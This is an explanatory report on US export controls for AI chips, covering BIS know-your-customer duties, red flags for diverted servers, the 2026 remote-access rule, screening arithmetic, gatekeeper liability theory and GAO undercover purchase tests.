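# Can suppliers of AI hardware detect false end-use claims?

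## Who sells AI hardware and what they must check

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, mainly to keep them out of China. Nvidia and AMD, which design most of these chips, and the firms that build computers around them may ship to many buyers without a licence. For other buyers they need a licence from the government, which almost always refuses it for some of them. Whether a sale needs a licence, and how likely the government is to grant one, depends on who the buyer is, what it will do with the machines and where they will be installed. The seller learns most of this from the buyer, and a buyer that expects a refusal has a motive to lie.

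The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. In these rules, the end user is the person or organisation that will finally possess or use the goods, and the end use is what that user will do with them. Buyers often declare both, along with the destination, in a signed end-user statement. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the seller's own checks on a buyer's identity, owners, business and intended use. Diversion means moving goods to a user, use or place other than the one the buyer declared.

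### One server, from designer to data centre

A common AI server contains eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia designs the chip and pays a foundry, the Taiwanese company TSMC, to manufacture it. Nvidia then sells the chips, usually eight to a board, to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them into complete computers and sells those. Nvidia knows the largest final buyers well because it courts the big cloud companies directly. For a smaller order, it may have only the buyer's name that the server maker passes on.

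In a direct sale, the server maker's sales staff are the people most likely to meet the buyer. They agree the configuration, ask what power and cooling the site can supply, arrange installation and answer warranty calls, and any of these conversations can expose a customer that does not understand what it has ordered. But many servers are sold through a distributor, which buys in bulk, or a reseller, which sells machines together with setup and support. The reseller then deals with the buyer, and the server maker receives only a purchase order and perhaps an end-user statement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats this missing information as a warning sign. It gives the example of a distributor ordering chipmaking equipment that the supplier would normally customise or install for the final user. The distributor will not run the equipment itself, so the seller does not know who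 will. BIS says the same concern applies to advanced computing items, where a seller would typically know who the final user is.

The freight forwarder then books the transport and handles customs documents. It sees boxes, weights, a product code and a delivery address, but rarely meets the people who will use the machine. BIS considers it suspicious when the paperwork names a forwarder as the product's final destination. Banks see where the money comes from. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises them to watch for payments from companies not named on the shipping documents, and for young firms that begin moving large sums shortly after a new export control.

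The data centre is at the end of the route. Its operator can see the server, read its serial number and measure the power it draws. If the operator only rents out floor space, it may know nothing about what the server is used for. If the server's owner rents out computing time over the internet, the people using the chips can be in another country, and only the owner's account records show who they are.

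The facts that would reveal a false order are often split among different companies. The bank may know that the money came from a firm in Shenzhen, and the forwarder may know that the delivery address is a warehouse, but the server maker knows neither fact unless someone shares it.

### What a buyer can lie about

A buyer can lie about its identity, most simply by ordering through a shell company, a registered company with little or no business of its own. One reason to do so is that the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. (In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies majority-owned by listed organisations, then two months later suspended that extension for a year.) Such lies leave traces in company registries, ownership records and the name of whoever pays the invoice.

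A buyer can also lie about what it will use the hardware for. In these cases the company and address are real and the servers go to the declared location, but a laboratory that declared medical research runs weapons simulations, or a cloud company that promised to serve local businesses rents its chips to a Chinese AI developer. A registry search won't reveal the lie, because the registry information is accurate. The evidence is created after delivery, in logs of who used the servers and for what.

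A buyer can lie about where the hardware is going, for example by declaring Malaysia as the destination and then sending the servers on to China. Before delivery, an odd shipping route or a declared site that could not house the servers can reveal the lie. After delivery, an inspector can visit the site to check whether the servers are there.

These lies often occur together, since a shell company set up to smuggle chips will misstate all three things. But a check that exposes one lie can be useless against another. For example, a seller that has checked the passports of a buyer's owners still does not know where the servers will be in six months.

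### When the law makes a seller ask

Many of the export rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a problem, which the regulations define broadly. The definition, as quoted in a 2004 Bureau of Industry and Security notice, covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, the test comes down to what the seller really thought was happening. The blog says the "high probability" language has been in the export rules since 1996 and has a longer history in US anti-bribery law, where it applies to companies that pay bribes through an agent and deliberately avoid learning about it.

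BIS explains how to comply with this standard in its know-your-customer guidance, a supplement to the regulations that BIS says does not change them. The steps, in order, are as follows.

A seller first looks for red flags, which are facts about an order that should make it inquire before shipping. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter that finds none has "no affirmative duty" to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer has said, unless the regulations expressly require it elsewhere. The exporter may also copy the customer's statements into its own export filings. Once a red flag appears, the seller has a duty to look into it and ask about the end use, end user and final destination. It then reconsiders all the information it has. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they do not, the seller should either drop the sale or give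 BIS the facts, for instance in a licence application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks BIS later saying that it had "knowledge".

The published red flags are mostly common sense. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, turns down routine installation and training, or is vague about delivery dates. Some later additions are more relevant to the AI trade: a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of an organisation on the Entity List, or one asking for a product that the seller originally designed for a company now on that list.

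The guidance also warns against what BIS calls self-blinding. A company may not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for example by telling its salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the real end use. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. The guidance adds that the law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. If one salesperson knows that the buyer is a front, the company may be liable even if its compliance department did not know.

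Suppliers must not avoid information about a buyer, but this is much less demanding than having to seek it out. The duty to inquire applies to information that "comes to your firm", so it works best against buyers who lie carelessly. A buyer that supplies consistent papers, gives a plausible reason for the order and pays from the right account may never trigger it.

### What a mistake can cost

If a shipment needed an export licence and had none, BIS can bring a civil case against the seller whatever the seller believed, which lawyers call strict liability. Being deceived is not a complete defence, though it weighs heavily in whether BIS pursues a case and how large a penalty it seeks. However, some licence requirements apply only if the seller has certain knowledge, and a seller that lacked that knowledge and did not ignore warning signs has not broken those rules.

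The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 764.3 Sanctions* refers to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the size of civil penalties. The Compute Law Blog puts the current maximum at $374,474 per violation. The Act also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is higher, as it nearly always is for AI servers. The maximum on a $50 million order would be $100 million. Criminal cases require wilful conduct and carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which could be worse for a hardware firm than either penalty.

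BIS often runs a civil investigation while the Justice Department runs a criminal one. Morrison Foerster describes two settlements. In July 2025, a US supplier of chip-design software settled a case over exports to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List, with a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. In January 2026, a European company paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items to a Chinese foundry on the same list.

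### Red flags for data centres

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration for licensing AI chips worldwide. At the same time it published guidance on how smugglers divert AI chips, including warning signs specific to data centres and to companies that rent out computing. Morrison Foerster reports that one warning sign is a customer whose power, cooling and floor space don't match the deployment it describes.

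Asking where the servers will run and how they will be powered is a better check than most, because their power needs limit where they can operate. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a buyer that orders 1,000 of them needs some 10 megawatts for the servers alone. The buyer should be able to name the building and show the electricity contract, which a trading firm with a rented office cannot do. Even if the building is genuine, the check does not show who will log in once the servers are running.

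The law firm also advises sellers to look harder at customers without the business history or technical staff to match their order, opaque ownership, routes through common transshipment hubs, requests to relabel or repackage goods, and deals where the purchaser, recipient and payer are three different companies. It presents this advice as consistent with the BIS guidance. Morrison Foerster observe that many of the smuggling schemes charged in 2025 showed the red flags in the guidance, and that officials now expect intermediaries to spot them. But this observation relies on hindsight, because prosecutors describe the orders that turned out to be suspect, and nobody has published a count of the honest orders that looked the same at the time.

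### Licences for H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. Under a new rule in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case, provided that the chips ship from the United States and the exporter makes a long list of certifications.

Part of the list concerns supply. American customers must not have to wait because of the exports, and the computing power sent to China and Macau must stay at or below half of what US customers have received of the same product. The rest concerns the customer:

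- The exporter must obtain from the company receiving the chips a description of the KYC procedures that will keep barred parties from using them remotely, and must give it to BIS.
- It must list the intended remote users that are in, or have their ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- It must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, and that no military user will have remote access.
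- If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter must verify that it will not pass AI models trained on the chips to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
- It must describe the physical security of the site.

This is a much fuller inquiry than the ordinary guidance requires, and the seller must make it even when nothing looks suspicious. Yet nearly all of the answers originate with the buyer. The exporter may even do its verifying "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which means by asking the recipient. The only independent examination in the scheme is of the chips. A US laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample before export and confirm their performance. The test can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not who will use it. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it considers appropriate, and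 the value of the customer conditions depends largely on how often it does.

The relaxation does not extend to Chinese companies abroad. An application to supply a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so the firm has a stronger reason to hide its ownership there than at home.

### The rule of November 2026

Renting was the larger gap. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from giving remote access to customers who could not have bought the chips. A Chinese AI developer could rent servers in Malaysia instead of smuggling them out.

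The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this. It is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect while the agency was still collecting comments, and it has been in force since 19 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). At the time, the Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

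The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A government official now reviews orders from all other buyers in those countries before they ship. The exemption makes a buyer's ownership newly important, because a buyer that can pass as the subsidiary of an American company avoids the review.

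The control on data centres applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most relevant of these countries here. Commercial recommender systems, like those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt.

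"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. BIS introduced this measure of a chip's computing speed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Multiplying by bit length gives more credit for work on longer, more precise numbers, and where a chip handles several lengths the highest result counts. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with multiplications and additions already counted separately. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s,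 or 95 servers of eight chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so some 330 of those would reach it. Either number would fit in a modest data hall, and the leading AI companies train on clusters more than a hundred times larger.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites on a common network that share resources and work as a unified whole. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, whoever holds the chips then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

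A server maker will find end-use claims hard to check. It knows how many chips it ships, but not how a cloud company will divide them among tenants next year, or whether a tenant with a Singapore address has a parent company in Beijing. The data centre operator is better placed to check because it signs the contracts and keeps the access records, but it also earns rent from the tenants, which gives it a financial incentive not to question their claims.

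BIS writes in its summary of the rule that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership from China and the other countries concerned. This seems to require them to verify what customers tell them in every case, but the licence requirement for data centres still depends on knowledge. It is not clear how BIS would treat an exporter that made ordinary inquiries, saw no red flag and turned out to be wrong. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

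Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have a separate deadline. They must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that within days of the rule's release, Nvidia was warning customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

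## What a seller can and cannot infer before a sale

A seller screening an order must use facts that the buyer supplied or could have arranged to judge how likely the buyer is to be lying. These facts help only if honest buyers can produce them more easily than dishonest ones. The signed end-user statement does badly on this test. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) calls end-use certificates "self-representations" and points out that a buyer planning a diversion will not admit it on the form.

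Sellers still have reason to collect the statement, because a careless buyer may contradict itself, for example by giving a phone number from a different country than its office. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells exporters to look for such mismatches. But a complete and consistent statement should barely raise a seller's confidence in the order.

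### What each signal costs to fake and to check

The BIS guidance lists eleven red flags and seven checks for AI chips. Most of them concern the signals below. Sellers can also consider the source of payment. The costs are rough judgements.

| Signal | Cost to a false buyer | Cost to the seller of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company age | Little for a new company; more for an old one, which the buyer has to acquire | Minutes, where the registry is public |
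| Website | A few hundred dollars or less | Minutes, or longer to compare the English version with the local one |
| Owners | Fees for a stand-in shareholder or a holding company abroad | A database subscription and some hours of work; sometimes impossible where the law keeps owners' names secret |
| Source of payment | A bank account in the right name and a way to move money into it | Nothing to read the name on the account; only banks can see where the money came from |
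| Order size against power and premises | Little for a letter from a data centre; millions of dollars a year for real capacity | Little for a letter; a few thousand dollars and some days for a visit |
| Past orders | Years of ordinary purchases, or the price of a firm that has made them | Nothing for the seller's own records; rivals' records are usually out of reach |

Nearly all of this evidence is cheap to fake compared with an order worth tens of millions of dollars. The main exception is real data centre capacity, provided that the seller does more than collect a letter. BIS advises sellers to obtain a written statement that the data centre has the necessary infrastructure and that the end user may operate there. It describes a site visit, or a check by an independent auditor, as best practice, and recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more. For data centres using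 H100 servers, the November 2026 rule applies from roughly 1 megawatt, so a seller that gave extra scrutiny only to sites of 10 megawatts or more would overlook some that are several times above the new limit.

Company age has become less useful for detecting false claims. BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the chip controls began. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and much of the AI cloud business grew after that, so many honest buyers are also young firms with no earlier orders. Suppose that 2% of all orders are false, and that 90% of false buyers and 60% of honest ones fail this test. A failure would then raise the seller's estimate that an order is false from 2% to only 3%. An address shared with a company on the Entity List is much stronger evidence. If 10% of false buyers and 0.1% of honest ones had such an address, finding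 one would raise the estimate from 2% to 67%, though the check would miss 90% of false buyers.

A seller also can't treat five clean signals as five independent pieces of evidence. BIS's list is public, and someone who sets up a company with the right owners will usually give it a website too. Because the same chips serve civilian and military work, a seller can learn much more from these signals about who the buyer is than about what it will do with the servers.

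### How many flags are right

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 orders are false, and that a seller's checks catch 70% of the false orders and wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones. The checks flag 14 false orders and 49 honest ones, so only 22% of the flagged orders are false. Most flagged orders are honest even though the checks are fairly good, because honest orders outnumber false ones 980 to 20. The 937 orders that pass still include 6 false ones, so an order that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being false, compared with 2% before the checks.

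These results depend heavily on how common false orders are. If only 2 in 1,000 orders were false, as might be the case among a server maker's established customers, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct. If 200 in 1,000 were false, perhaps among new resellers in a smuggling hub, 78% would be correct. A seller that responds the same way to flags from both groups will be too harsh with the established customers or too lenient with the new resellers.

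Because the flags are this unreliable, it makes sense to check a flagged buyer further before refusing the sale, as the BIS guidance also requires. Suppose the seller visits the sites of all 63 flagged buyers, correctly identifying 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejecting 5% of the honest ones. About 13 false buyers and 2 honest ones then fail both checks, and 84% of the final refusals are correct. The seller still misses the 6 false orders that raised no flag.

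### Trying another seller

A refused buyer can go to a competitor. Suppose a false buyer tries up to three sellers, each of which has a 70% chance of catching it, independently of the others. The chance that all three refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the buyer succeeds about 66% of the time. Of the 20 false buyers, about 13 would get servers, compared with 6 if each tried only one seller. With five sellers, the chance of success rises to 83%.

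Real sellers' checks are not fully independent. If sellers all consult the same database of company owners, they will tend to catch and miss the same buyers, so a buyer refused by one is less likely to succeed with another. But a buyer can also learn from a refusal and correct whatever gave it away. If that lowers the second seller's chance of catching it to 50% and the third's to 30%, the buyer will succeed with one of the three about 90% of the time.

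A seller can improve its own record without reducing smuggling. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang argues that competing companies have an incentive to adopt visible checks that send wrongdoers elsewhere. Their rivals then have to match those checks, and the whole industry may spend more than the checks are worth.

If sellers shared refusals and every later seller followed the first one, the false buyer's chance of success would fall back to 30%. It would be 49% if later sellers recognised a refused buyer only half the time, and 38% if they did so 80% of the time. Recognition depends on what the sellers share. A list of company names would soon be out of date because names are easy to change, whereas directors, delivery sites and sources of payment are harder to change.

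A shared blacklist makes honest buyers more likely to be shut out of the market. If three sellers check an honest buyer independently, the chance that all three refuse is about one in 8,000. If the other two follow the first seller's refusal, the chance is one in 20. In the example, a shared blacklist would keep 7 more buyers with false claims from getting servers, but it would also shut 49 honest buyers out of the market. Sellers would do better to share the reason for a refusal, so that the next seller knows what to examine and can still approve the order.

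Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. As an encouraging precedent, they cite a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

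The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence for most buyers in five high-risk countries. Because it receives all the applications, it may notice a buyer that returns through a different seller, even if the sellers share no information. A buyer can still avoid the Bureau by declaring another country or passing as American-owned.

### When refusing pays

Consider a seller deciding what to do with a flagged order. Let m be its profit on the order, q the chance that the order is false, p the chance that the government catches and penalises the seller if it ships a false order, and F the penalty. Shipping earns m and carries an expected penalty of q × p × F, and refusing earns nothing. If money is all that matters, refusing pays when

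q × p × F > m

At an assumed profit margin of 10%, a $170 million order earns a profit m of $17 million. The maximum fine F is twice the order's value, or $340 million, and q is the 22% from the screening example. Refusing the order then pays if p is above 17 ÷ (0.22 × 340), or about 23%. This threshold is the same for an order of any size, because the profit and the maximum fine are both proportional to the order's value.

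At a 50% margin, the break-even p is above 100%, so the fine alone could never give the seller a financial reason to refuse a flagged order. But m counts only the profit the seller loses by refusing. When servers are scarce and another customer will buy them next week, that loss may be 1% of the price, which lowers the break-even p to about 2%.

Without checks, a seller sees every order as having a 2% chance of carrying a false end-use claim. At a 10% margin, it would have no financial reason to refuse any order, even if the government caught every violation. Checks produce red flags that oblige the seller to give up sales, so a seller that cares only about profit may prefer not to look. BIS addresses this by banning self-blinding, the deliberate avoidance of such information.

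The seller can also make a site visit before deciding. With the success rates assumed above, a visit would stop about 24% of flagged orders. On an order of this size, it would cost the seller about $4 million in expected profit and remove about 90% of the expected penalty. A visit is worth its cost once p exceeds 6%, well below the 23% needed to justify refusing the order outright.

Few sales are likely to have a p as high as 23%. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald) reports that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on shipments to China and Hong Kong (Parker Poe, 2026). Even if an inspector finds that chips are missing, the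 seller may not be held responsible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) states that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Selling through a reseller can therefore lower p.

Aarne and Grunewald propose raising p by requiring importers to hire private auditors accredited by BIS. They estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year. At that detection rate, p would reach 23% if the government penalised the seller in about a quarter of the cases it discovered. Rewards for informants could also raise p. Lawfare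 reports that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner have introduced a bill to create a reward programme at BIS, modelled on the one run by the US securities regulator.

The inequality leaves out prison, loss of export rights and damage to reputation, which are all further reasons to refuse the sale. If a conviction also cost the company $1 billion in profits on other exports, the break-even p would fall from 23% to about 6%. Prison is harder to include because individual employees face it, and their gain from the sale may be a commission. The calculation also assumes the maximum fine, but BIS often has reason to seek less from a seller that the buyer deceived. If the fine equalled the order's value rather than twice that value, the break-even p would be 45%.

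### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

Export law makes sellers responsible for stopping lies that other people tell. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, called them gatekeepers because they can withhold the cooperation that a wrongdoer needs. The article sets four conditions for the strategy to work:

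- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- The gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Direct penalties do little to deter a shell company, which has few assets to seize and whose real owners may be in China. Sellers also have little incentive to catch false claims. Huang explains that when an auditor misses a fraud, investors trust its other clients less, so the auditor loses business. Server makers face little such pressure from customers, because a hospital's servers work just as well if the supplier also sold some to a smuggler.

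Server makers have more trouble meeting the condition about alternatives, as the 66% figure shows. Nvidia comes closer to meeting it because it is the original seller of all its chips. But Nvidia often knows less about a buyer than the reseller does, and a buyer refused by one reseller can easily find another.

The checks are cheap for large orders, but it is unclear whether p is high enough to make sellers act on the results. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, whose argument Huang summarises, warned that gatekeepers who cannot tell good clients from bad ones may charge everyone for the risk and drive the good ones away. In the example, this seems a minor problem for most buyers. With p at 23%, the expected penalty is 0.3% of the price for an order that passed the checks and about 10% for a flagged order, so the 49 honest buyers with flags would bear most of the burden.

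Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers report suspicions to a regulator, as banks do, in return for immunity. Reporting costs a seller much less than refusing a sale. If a report on the $170 million order cost $20,000 in staff time and protected the seller from the fine, it would be worth the expense at a p of only 0.03%. Tuch supports the idea but thinks the immunity is difficult to design. Broad immunity gives a company less reason to keep checking once it has filed its report, while under narrow immunity the report may increase the company's liability by showing that it had seen red flags. Tuch would also encourage gatekeepers working on the same transaction to pool what they know, since it is possible that none would become suspicious alone. This suits AI hardware, where the bank, the forwarder and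 the server maker each see a different part of the deal.

When reporting is easy, firms can report too much. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that face fines for failing to report money laundering. It shows that excessive fines push banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, so investigators learn less from each report. Suppose a server maker, fearing penalties, tightened its checks until they caught 80% of false orders but also flagged 15% of honest ones. For every 1,000 orders, it would catch 2 more false ones and flag 98 more honest ones, and the share of flags that were correct would fall from 22% to 10%.

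Some evidence suggests that enforcement need not have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. The study covers inspections and Takáts's warning is about excessive fines, so they can both be right. Together they favour raising p over raising F, though sellers of AI servers handle far fewer transactions than banks and may respond differently.

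US officials already speak of companies as gatekeepers. Arnold & Porter's *From Compliance Department to Counterintelligence Function* (2026) quotes a March 2026 Justice Department statement that puts businesses and their employees "at the forefront of protecting the national security". According to Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026), the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, which adds to the burden of compliance.

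### Proposals for KYC on computing power

In 2023, Egan and Heim worked out a detailed know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies, after Microsoft had called for such checks on AI computing. The scheme would cover only customers using about as much computation as training a model like GPT-4 took, a run estimated to cost $50 million. The provider would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registries, ask what the computing was for and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. It would also keep records of refusals and track each customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

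A cloud company has an advantage over a seller of servers because it can cut off a customer at any time. In the screening example, the seller has no further control over the 6 buyers whose false claims it missed. A cloud company that caught 20% of its remaining customers with false claims each month would find 74% of them within six months.

Customers could evade the threshold, though. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting their deposits. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split their computing in the same way, so they want providers to share information. They also concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, since some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. They suggest looking at chip-hours and at how the chips are networked, which can help distinguish training a model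 from running one but does not reveal whom the model is for.

The history of US bank regulation supports the point about p. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers.

Avellar and Grunewald apply KYC to the sale of the chips themselves. For high-risk orders, an exporter would collect details of owners, directors, intended use and installation sites, then use commercial software to search for links to restricted companies. They rate this "medium", which means it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer can evade it, for instance if the software's ownership data is out of date. They rate checks of the declared use against the buyer's line of business "low", because a buyer can set up or acquire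 a front company in a suitable business. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

The fuller checks apply only to orders that already look risky, so, like the site visits in the screening example, they would make refusals more accurate but miss the false buyers that raised no flag. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors review whether exporters made the required checks, which would make self-blinding riskier. Exporters would file a standard form with BIS confirming that they had screened the customer and resolved any red flags. As described, the form covers customers that passed, so a buyer that three companies had turned away would not appear in the system until a fourth accepted it.

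## Undercover purchases that tested sellers

The examples in the previous section assumed that a seller's checks catch 70% of false orders. One way to measure the real rate is to place false orders on purpose. Undercover buyers know that their own stories are false, so every sale they complete is a false order that the seller's checks missed. Criminal cases cannot show this rate because they leave out false orders that were never discovered.

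The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has run several undercover tests on sellers of military parts and radioactive materials. Three political scientists ran much larger tests by email on banks and on firms that set up shell companies.

### Military and dual-use parts

In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators incorporated a fictitious company, gave it a website and a rented mailbox in the United States, and used it to contact sellers. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) describes twelve cases. The investigators made ten purchases, which cost between $78 and $3,600 each and about $14,300 in total. The items included a switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon, an accelerometer suitable for "smart" bombs, a gyro chip of a kind used to steer missiles, a night-vision scope and a used engine computer for the F-16 fighter. An eleventh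 seller lent them two encrypted military radios free of charge and offered an investigator a job selling more. The twelfth confirmed that it would have sold them an oscilloscope, which they did not buy because it cost over $7,500. Kutz lists only sellers that agreed, so the twelve cases do not show how often such attempts succeed.

Several sellers did run some checks. At least four asked for an end-user statement, which the investigators filled with false information. The accelerometer's maker, for instance, received a promise that the device was for research and would not be exported. The seller of the F-16 computer also searched public records for the fictitious buyer and noticed nothing suspicious. A body-armour seller saw that the billing and delivery addresses differed, so it phoned the credit card company to make sure the card was valid, but this could not establish who the buyer was.

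The night-vision seller had a policy of selling only to the military and police. The investigators got around it by signing up as a dealer, and could then have ordered many more scopes. The seller later said the dealer was responsible for export licences. A server maker that sells through a reseller is in a similar position.

None of the sellers had to investigate a domestic buyer, though they could be liable if they had reason to know that the buyer meant to export the goods. The maker of an inclinometer, a tilt sensor that smugglers had previously sent to Iran, said it had seen none of BIS's red flags in the order, and Kutz agreed. The test therefore measured what sellers do voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about exporters, who must resolve red flags, than about firms whose customers take delivery in the United States and ship the goods abroad themselves.

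GAO also tested that second step by mailing dummy versions of some items, with false paperwork, to a country known as a transshipment point. Nobody opened the boxes. Officials at the State and Commerce Departments and in law enforcement were not surprised. Several agencies said they had no practical way to search every parcel, and Kutz concluded that such exports should be stopped at the original sale. The sellers' reactions were modest. One manufacturer dropped a dealer that had failed to check military identity cards as promised, and a distributor said it would consider voluntary controls on its website.

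Government suppliers can make the same mistake. In late 2016, GAO investigators began using a fictitious agency and a fictitious law to apply to a Pentagon programme that passes surplus equipment to law enforcement. According to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017), officials suggested changes to the application by email, approved it and let the investigators collect controlled items.

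### Radioactive materials

Buyers of dangerous radioactive material need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its role. Sellers can therefore rely on the licence as well as the buyer's word. GAO tested both the officials who issue these licences and the sellers who accept them.

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators submitted nearly identical licence applications for two companies that existed only on paper, one to the NRC and one to a state. An NRC examiner phoned with corrections, and the licence arrived about four weeks after the application, without a visit or a meeting. The NRC's guidance listed twelve ways to check an applicant, but examiners could skip them if they saw no reason for suspicion. (BIS's know-your-customer guidance works in a similar way.) The investigators then altered the licence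 to remove its limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. One offered twice as many machines as they had asked for, with a bulk discount. A supplier's representative said the company compared orders with the quantity on the licence but did not ask the NRC whether the licence was accurate.

The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office before deciding. The company had no office, so the investigators withdrew. The NRC later told the Senate that the state was Maryland.

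The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it looked for a remedy. NRC (2007) then announced that it would visit every new applicant for this class of licence or require them to appear in person, and played down the danger of a bomb made from the machines. According to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008), an independent panel found another weakness. The NRC had published its whole procedure, so GAO knew in advance everything the examiners would do. BIS's red flags are also public, so buyers of AI hardware can study them in advance.

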